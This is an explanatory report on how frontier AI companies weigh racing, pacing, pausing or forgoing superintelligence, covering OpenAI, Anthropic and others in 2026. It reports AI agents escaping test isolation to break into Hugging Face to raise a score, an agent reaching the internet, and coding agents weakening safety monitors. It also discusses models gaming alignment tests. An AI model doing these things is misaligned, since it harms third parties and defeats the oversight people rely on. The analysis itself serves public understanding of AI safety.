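# How AI companies decide whether to pursue, pause or forgo superintelligence

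## What can a company choose to do about superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For example, a single system would qualify if it made better discoveries than the best biologists, wrote better software than the best engineers and drafted better contracts than the best lawyers. Beating people at one task is not enough. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, is far better than a skilled researcher at speeding up a small training program. But Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, that the company's models still fall well short of people in judging which goals to pursue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman still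 treat superintelligence as a future development and call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

A frontier company trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both frontier companies.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. The best-known failure of alignment happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

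Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, and it comes in degrees. Engineers who have Claude write code for the next Claude are already doing some of it. In the full form, a model would design, train and test its successor with no human intervention or understanding. Statements about recursive self-improvement can seem to conflict because they refer to different degrees of it. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote of the full form that "we are not there yet". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the partial form was "starting to happen" across the industry.

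Until recently, companies had little to decide about superintelligence. Amodei thinks that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because models then could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive people effectively, so studying them would have revealed little about how to make powerful models safe. By 2026, models were doing a growing share of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that companies might have to slow down as this automation advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, 2026). Within days, Amodei, Altman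 and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for slower progress.

### Six courses of action

A frontier company has roughly six courses open to it, whether or not it takes the danger seriously.

| Choice | What the company does | What it gives up | What would show that it is doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Builds stronger models as fast as money and chips allow | Time to study one model before building the next | Rivals' launches set its dates, and safety findings never delay its work |
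| Build only with proof of safety | Takes each step up in capability only after showing that its safeguards suffice | Every step it cannot justify, however profitable | Published evidence before each step, and at least one step refused |
| Pace | Keeps developing, but limits how fast capabilities grow | Part of its lead over rivals | A stated speed limit, and outsiders who measure the actual speed |
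| Pause | Stops a named activity for a time, or until it meets a condition | Weeks or months of progress in that activity | A start date, a condition for resuming, and evidence that it met the condition |
| Stop alone | Halts frontier development without waiting for rivals to agree | Its lead, and in time its place at the frontier | No new frontier models while rivals go on making them |
| Abstain | Chooses not to build superintelligence at all | Whatever profit and influence superintelligence would bring | A ceiling on capability that it respects even when it could go higher |

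"Proof" in the second row means evidence good enough to act on, since nobody can prove mathematically how a large model will behave in the world.

Most of the drawbacks in the third column are a loss of lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the company's current capability. According to ABC News, Amodei says the gap between American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve months. If a company is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks while its rival keeps up its speed, it loses about half its lead. That is why Amodei can call a six-week delay "substantial", even though it would hardly matter in most industries.

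Companies rarely accept the label in the table's first row. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success and so pushes its competitors to copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post quoted by Outlook Business that Anthropic warns of catastrophe and then decides to "race ahead anyway". Neither description is enough to establish whether Anthropic is pacing. If it is, someone outside the company should be able to measure that, which is why the table includes its last column.

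Pausing is one way to pace, which is partly why the two are easy to confuse. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. A company could do that without ever pausing. It could also pause without pacing, by stopping for two weeks and then making up the time.

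The fifth row covers a company that gives up frontier development as a whole and doesn't expect to restart soon. A pause by one company is, strictly, also a company stopping alone, but it is a smaller step. OpenAI has paused training twice, and neither pause came close to giving up frontier development. The second time, in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

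A company also doesn't have to pick a single row, since the rows describe conduct at a given moment and a company can move between them within weeks. Over the autumn of 2026, OpenAI paused training, promised policy proposals for pacing, and proposed that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. It also named a condition for abstaining. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

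### What exactly stops

A "pause" can mean a halt to AI development as a whole or a delay to work on a single model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay to one stage of work on Anthropic's next model, but rejected the broader kind of pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

A frontier company can stop at least four activities separately:

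- Releasing a model, which means giving customers or the public access to it.
- Training a model. This begins with pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of data, and goes on to later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.
- Using a model internally for AI research, where it writes code and runs experiments that help to produce its successors.
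- Doing capability research at all, by which is meant the wider search, by people or machines, for ways to make future models stronger. Small experiments can carry this on when no large training run is under way.

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public but let its own researchers use it, so the decision did not slow the research that the model was speeding up. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company declined to release the model publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, though Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower.

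OpenAI did roughly the reverse in September. After an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) got out of its test environment and onto the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the service through which other firms use OpenAI's models carried on as before, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

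Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was narrower still. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January and left its current models on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller internal research and development continues in the meantime, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), a second-hand summary and the weakest source on this episode. Amodei also announced an experimental rule for the third activity. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

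None of these steps was a general end to capability research, which is the one stop that would touch the whole path to superintelligence.

A company can restrict a model's release, training or internal use, and each restriction guards against a different danger. Withholding a release keeps a model away from criminals, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. Halting training delays a more dangerous model but lets existing models keep speeding up research. Limiting internal use most directly affects recursive self-improvement, but it is the hardest restriction for outsiders to see because it doesn't remove a product or delay a launch.

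### Goal, policy, commitment, act

Companies announce all these choices in similar language, but their statements differ greatly in what happens if the company changes its mind.

When a company states a goal, it tells the public what it hopes or intends to do, and it breaks no rule by dropping that goal later. OpenAI's wish to limit how far superintelligence outstrips people is one such goal. Altman and Brockman want the limits to evolve, and would let them loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their essay, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point as long as each company can loosen its own limits, but his criticism goes too far if rival companies or a government end up setting the limits together, which is what OpenAI is asking for.

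A revisable policy is a rule that a company writes for itself and can rewrite. The main examples are safety frameworks, published rules that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a company must have before it continues. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this made stronger safeguards mandatory under the framework. A policy like this constrains a company more than a goal does, because anyone can compare the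 company's conduct with the text. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged whether Astra had crossed it, and it can amend both the threshold and the consequences.

A binding commitment is one that somebody outside the company can enforce through a law, a licence or a contract. In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He says Anthropic had begun working with them by November. Keeping that promise matters, but it was not binding, because no court or regulator could have compelled the company to keep it. Amodei seems to recognize this, since he calls Anthropic's measures voluntary, hopes "to formalize" them over time, and asks for legislation that would bind every frontier company.

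Observed acts are things a company has done, such as OpenAI's halts to training and Anthropic's decision not to begin pretraining in November. Compared with promises, they are better evidence of what a company will do when it has to give something up, but they don't oblige it to do the same next time.

Amodei's November essay combines an act, a plan, a policy and a set of goals. Anthropic's missed November start is an act. The January date is only a plan, and he says the company will push it back if safety progress by then is not good enough. The 14-day wait is an experimental policy, and his five principles for legislation are goals. A headline saying that Anthropic "is slowing down" covers all of them, so a reader who wants to know how much has changed has to consider each one separately.

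The distinction matters most for conditional promises. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that if companies had a reliable way to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a prediction about a future choice that depends on a checking system that did not exist when they wrote. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told Outlook Business that Anthropic wants people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". Nobody can yet show whether he is right, because the condition has never been met. Companies' actions are easier to judge, but much of the public evidence about them also comes from the companies' own announcements. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is stronger evidence than most, because METR's researchers examined the company's internal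 data and interviewed its staff.

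## What do the leading companies say they are building?

Several of the largest AI developers say they expect to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, though they use different names for the goal. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft and the start-up Safe Superintelligence call it superintelligence, while Anthropic calls it "powerful AI". Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek more often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. Few of these companies have set a target date, and their plans for keeping these systems safe range from long technical reports to a sentence or two.

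### Seven companies and their goals

OpenAI has the most definite timetable, although its date is for a step towards superintelligence rather than superintelligence itself. In a post titled *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), the company said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision to advance both AI methods and alignment. OpenAI says it has already met an easier goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

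OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a layered safety plan: sealed-off computing environments for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them, and added protections against misuse when the public does. For training, the company wants safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star", so it does not yet have them in full. OpenAI also admits that it does "not yet know how" to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

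Anthropic's Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he wrote that it is likely to arrive if the scaling laws (the long-observed pattern that more computing power yields more capable models) hold for only another year or two. He presents this timing, mid-2027 to mid-2028, as a forecast rather than a target. Anthropic's technical plan is to shape how its models behave, look inside them to see what they are doing, and hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei also wants outsiders to test every large model for its ability to escape human control and to automate AI research, and the government to have the power to block any model that fails.

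Anthropic and OpenAI both talk about pacing, but they differ on full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants legal speed limits to prevent it. OpenAI says that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, but also calls progress toward an aligned form of it important for its mission.

Google DeepMind says it is committed to "solving intelligence" to advance science. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper its researchers published in April 2025, calls it plausible that developers will build AGI by 2030. Two months later, Demis Hassabis, who then led the lab, said that AGI would let people colonize the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, 2025). The researchers' safety plan has two parts. The first is to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge its work.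 The second is to limit the harm through monitoring and restricted access, since the training may have failed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both kinds of measure for a current model.

Meta's goal is "personal superintelligence". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a public letter in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta would bring it to everyone, so that people could use it to pursue their own aims. He gave no date. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing them and careful about which models it released openly. He described an intention more than a plan, and he did not address the hard problem that one person's aims can include harming another.

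SpaceXAI took its present form after Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Its stated purpose is to understand the universe. Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI could be smarter than any one person by the end of that year or the next, and smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031. His main safety idea is that an AI that cares about truth and is curious about the universe will want to keep humanity around, because people are interesting. The weakness of this idea is that an AI could find people interesting and still treat them badly, just as biologists experiment on mice that interest them.

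Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, has laid out a path to superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and was only a starting point. In his account, AI first learns from what people have written, then acts for them by using tools, and finally improves itself by learning directly from raw data about the physical world. This last stage is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic wants the law to limit. Wu set no date for superintelligence, but he planned for Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. He told people worried about living alongside a superior AI that he was optimistic about new ways of working together.

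DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, names AGI as its aim but says much less about what would follow. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, its researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with an outside filter added. Their tests measured whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, which is a different problem from keeping control of a system more capable than its makers.

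### Releasing models and learning from their use

Most of these companies release one model, watch what people do with it, fix what goes wrong and release a stronger one. There is a good case for this approach, because millions of users find failures that a few hundred testers miss, and governments and businesses get time to adapt to each step. A company that built in secret and then released a far stronger model would learn about its mistakes all at once. OpenAI followed this approach in September 2026, when it released Astra with stronger safeguards than it had required of earlier models.

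The method works only for failures that show up in use and that everybody survives. A model that behaves well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly would pass every round but the last. Companies also learn little from releasing a model about dangers that arise before release. For example, no customer could have warned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026, an average of one every 12 days. The pace is less alarming than it sounds, because these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not four separate leaps in capability. Still, 12 days is a short time to learn how the public uses a model.

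DeepSeek and Alibaba have both published the weights of major models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, so the developer cannot recall the model if it fails, though it can still learn from the failure.

### Using AI to align AI

Several plans also call for AI to do much of the alignment research. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team in 2024 but kept the idea, which it now gives as one reason for automating research: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

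The attraction is easy to see. If AI speeds up the work of making models stronger, human alignment researchers will fall behind unless something speeds them up as well. A company can train a new expert only over years, but it can start a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon. Spelled out, the strategy goes roughly like this:

1. The company builds a model that is good enough at research to help, but still weak enough for people to contain it and check its work.
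2. Researchers give it alignment problems, such as designing a test that exposes deception, or training a second model to watch the first.
3. People check the results, with help from other models.
4. The company uses the results that pass to align and monitor its next, stronger model.
5. The stronger model takes over the research, and the cycle begins again.

Using AI models for safety research can go wrong at the outset, because a model capable enough to help may already be dangerous. For example, a model that can design a good test for deception must understand how a deceptive model would try to pass it. There may be a period when models are capable enough to help and too weak to do serious harm, but nobody has shown how long it lasts.

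Checking a model's alignment research is harder still. Suppose a model reports a new training method that cuts lying by 90% on a standard test. Models trained this way may lie less, or they may have learned to recognize the test. Telling which is a large part of the alignment problem, so the people checking need some of the knowledge they hoped the model would supply. The model can mislead them even without bad intentions, because training rewards work that impresses whoever grades it, even if the work is wrong.

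Another risk is sabotage, deliberate or not. OpenAI disclosed on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, as EconoTimes noted in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Even if neither agent was trying to escape oversight, this matters a lot for the strategy of handing safety research to AI agents, because that research gives them access to the systems a company uses to monitor them.

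Mistakes can also pass from one generation to the next. Suppose each model has a 95% chance of aligning its successor properly, and any failure persists. The chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The 95% is invented, and the real figure could be higher or lower, but a strategy that relies on many handovers needs each one to be very reliable. Later models might improve the odds by catching earlier errors, but only if they are honest about what they find.

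The best reply to all this is that a company doesn't have to trust the AI systems that do its research very much. It can run them in a sealed environment, have an older and better understood model read everything they do, and adopt only results that people can verify. Researchers call this approach AI control, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on it. Checking a result is also often easier than discovering it. For example, an engineer can take ten minutes to confirm a software flaw that an agent took all night to find.

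This reply seems right for the next model or two, and for results that people can verify directly. It gets weaker as the gap grows between the model doing the research and the model monitoring it. It is weakest for claims about how a future system will behave when it is more capable than any system yet tested, and those are the claims that matter for superintelligence. The strategy therefore works better when models improve in small, slow steps, but the same research agents can also be used to make the steps bigger. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace.

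### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. On November 18 it followed up its September post with OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in which it estimated how often coding agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes reported these success rates:

| Research task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
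| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | No figure | 79%, August 1 to October 18 |
| Writing code that runs models for users | No figure | 25%, August 1 to October 18 |

The rates for longer tasks have risen quickly, but OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The grading is also uncertain, because for the September post OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention.

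Agents are better at some research tasks than others, which limits how much they can speed up research overall. If agents did half of all research work instantly, and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work instantly. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks, and that computing power may too. Agents wrote far more code in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what they produced.

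OpenAI's researchers find AI agents useful. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, up from just over $600 in August. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers see the agents as more than a convenience. OpenAI nevertheless describes humans as "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

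Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, according to Stokel-Walker. This share is a weak measure of research speed, since code is only one part of research. METR measures speed more directly, and its central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

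According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster.

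Google DeepMind's account from the same autumn looks quite different. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, the lab found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt reported that month that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. Then, in an interview published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster launches (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

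Both statements could be true. AI might be contributing a great deal while further gains get harder to find, leaving the pace of progress unchanged. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about a run of releases that continued after the October report. But he gave no figure, and a chief executive explaining a successful product launch has reasons to make it sound impressive. A company writing a safety report has a reason to understate acceleration, because a finding that it is rapid could mean stricter rules for the company. The October finding deserves more weight because it was based on an assessment, but it applies only to Google in October, not to the whole industry.

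Outsiders disagree about where this leads. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the companies' own data contradict forecasts like this. Extrapolating from benchmarks implies that the best models can do tasks of nearly 27 hours with 80% reliability. Naam estimates that this is 133 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents manage in real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times as long as those Google's agents manage (about 9 minutes).

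Naam's reliability figures are strong evidence against the idea that today's agents could run a laboratory by themselves. They are weaker evidence against the claim that research is speeding up, because an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher hours if she can quickly tell when it has failed. His comparison also provides little information about Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI and might be further ahead. The figures support the view that a substantial part of research is being automated, at a speed that differs between companies or at least between their ways of measuring it. Building an automated researcher by March 2028 would require agents to improve much further, especially at long tasks and at deciding what to work on.

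### At what risk would they stop?

None of these plans specifies a level of catastrophic risk at which the company would not go ahead. OpenAI writes that it will respond to "an unacceptable safety risk", including by slowing or stopping work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it doesn't say how large a risk is unacceptable. On the day it published this, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued, also without giving a number, that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

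OpenAI also says in *AI progress and recommendations* that a developer must be able to align a superintelligent system and control it reliably before releasing it. This condition applies to deployment, so a company could meet its literal terms while training such a system and using it in its own research, unless the company counts internal use as deployment.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would convince him of that, and it is easy to keep believing that AI can be built safely when a company's future depends on it. He prefers to compare AI with aviation, but American aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is extremely improbable, which they put at about one in a billion for each hour of flight. No AI company has offered anything similar for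 superintelligence. xAI did publish a number in its risk rules of August 2025, when it said it would deploy only models that lied less than half the time on a particular honesty test, but that limit is very generous and concerns lying rather than catastrophe.

The companies can fairly decline to estimate the probability that a future system will escape human control, because nobody knows how to calculate it and an invented figure would give false comfort. But they could name events that would make them stop. A company could announce, for example, that it will stop training stronger models whenever its agents disable monitoring, or whenever it can no longer use its alignment tests to distinguish an honest model from one that recognizes the test. Outsiders could then check whether the event had happened and whether the company had kept its word. When the standard is "unacceptable", people who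 agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether OpenAI promised to stop.

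## Why do people who fear superintelligence build it?

None of the companies names a risk it would refuse to take, and some of their employees think the risk is very high. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He did so even though, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future and that Anthropic could play an important part in that.

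People who make this choice seldom write it out as a formal argument, but most of what they say fits into six premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not any one company takes part.
- Premise 2: How dangerous it is depends on how its developers build it, so a careful company would run a lower risk than a careless one.
- Premise 3: A careful company at the front can get its rivals to copy its practices.
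- Premise 4: Safety research needs the strongest models, and the people who build them have the best access to them.
- Premise 5: A company that is ahead can later slow down and spend its lead on safety.
- Premise 6: The benefits are so large that delay costs lives.
- Conclusion: A careful company does more good by taking part than by staying out.

The argument from benefits differs from the rest because it could justify building superintelligence even if nobody else were trying to. Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic gains don't currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build superintelligence anyway.

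### Someone will build it anyway

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

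The premise has plenty of support. At least half a dozen well-funded companies are working towards superintelligence or something close to it, and Carlsmith points out that some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Dave Karpf objects that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable, and so changes what companies build. He is right that a law could make the premise false. But a company deciding what to do this month has to work with existing laws, and for its purposes the premise only has to be likely.

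Even if someone else would certainly build superintelligence, a careful company should not necessarily join in, because its entry might make the other developers more dangerous.

Let R be the risk of catastrophe if the careful company stays out. If it enters, it has a chance q of getting to superintelligence first, in which case the risk is r. Otherwise somebody else gets there first, and the risk is R plus d, where d is whatever the careful company's entry added by making the race faster or fiercer. The total risk with the company in the race is therefore

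q × r + (1 − q) × (R + d).

This is lower than R only if q(R − r) is greater than (1 − q)d. The left side is the good the company does by winning, and the right side is the harm it does by competing and losing. Suppose R is 20%, r is 10% and q is 0.3. The left side is 3 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 limits d to about 4.3 points. If the company's entry adds less risk than this, the world is safer with it in the race.

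All these numbers are invented, and the answer is quite sensitive to them:

| Chance the careful company wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if it had stayed out | Most its entry can add before it does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 4.3 points |
| 30% | 15% | 20% | 2.1 points |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 1.1 points |

A company with a small chance of winning, or one that is only slightly more careful than its rivals, has very little room for error. It also matters how sure the company is that somebody else would build superintelligence. Suppose the risk is 20% if the other companies continue, but there was a one-in-four chance they would stop, and the careful company's entry removed that chance. The risk would have been 15% without the newcomer and is 17% with it, even if competition makes no developer more reckless. So it has to be very likely that somebody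 else would build superintelligence even if the company stayed out.

### The Race to the Top

Anthropic's main reply is that its entry makes other companies safer, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". If so, d is below zero, and the company would reduce the total risk even if it had no chance of reaching superintelligence first.

Amodei describes several ways good practice could spread. Other developers can adopt a safety technique once Anthropic has published it. If talented people prefer to work for a responsible company, its competitors have a reason to become more responsible. When a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can better oversee the industry.

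Amodei's best example is recruiting. Anthropic has hired thousands of people, many of whom came because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate such effects because nobody directs them.

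This mechanism is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it a "cool dynamic" but worries that candidates may cite X to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about. Recruits also can reward only what they can see. They may know whether a company publishes its safety research, but they are unlikely to know how closely it monitors the agents that write its training code.

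Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but a critic partly agrees with him. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, written under the pseudonym CA23 (2026), calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A recent case also fits his claim. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed later that month, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The timing doesn't prove that one led to the other.

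*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Amodei said Anthropic's strategy works only for a company at the frontier. In November, Amodei wrote that it still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. These statements are compatible, because a company can be at the frontier without being first. But as Mowshowitz points out, the second statement weakens the case for trying to be first.

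### The price of being ahead

Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". When one company releases a much better model, its rivals learn that such a model is possible, their investors see what it earns, and their managers conclude that they have less time than they thought. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic therefore induces other companies to run two races, one to the "top" and one to superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's top "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the first race justifies the second.

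Anthropic seems to have once been more reluctant to advance the frontier of AI. Carlsmith cites some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed not to do so, and he believes it made sacrifices to hold back. He thinks its reluctance was genuine but did not last. He also thinks the company's researchers played a meaningful part in speeding up AI, including through Amodei's work on early GPT models before Anthropic was founded.

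Acceleration weakens the argument more than the table suggests, because a faster race also leaves the careful company less time for safety research. If the company's entry adds d to the risk whoever wins, including itself, entering does good only if d is less than q(R − r). With the original numbers, the limit on d falls from 4.3 points to 3. If each extra year of safety research would cut the risk by five points, bringing superintelligence forward by about seven months would cancel out all the good the company might do by winning.

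Nobody knows how far Anthropic has brought superintelligence forward. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI or Google is going in response. The defence is that rivals had their own money, chips and ambition, so adding or removing one company makes only a modest difference. That seems more convincing for the fifth company to enter than for the company that leads.

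Carlsmith compares the current AI industry with an imaginary one without Anthropic, and feels worse about the imaginary one. He cautions that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since some of them might be making other companies safer or advising governments. He also cautions that, because Anthropic has gathered so many safety-minded people in one place, the rest of the industry may look worse now than it would have been without Anthropic.

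### Studying the strongest models

Amodei writes that today's models, unlike the weak ones of 2023, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. For example, nobody could have studied how a swarm of agents cooperates in an attack, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face, before models could do it.

This is a good argument for having strong models to study, but a weaker one for building even stronger ones. If present models offer endless material for research, researchers could spend years on them without needing anything stronger. A supporter can answer that the most important dangers may appear only in stronger models, making research on today's models out of date. That's possible, but the same reasoning would apply to every later model, including one too dangerous to study.

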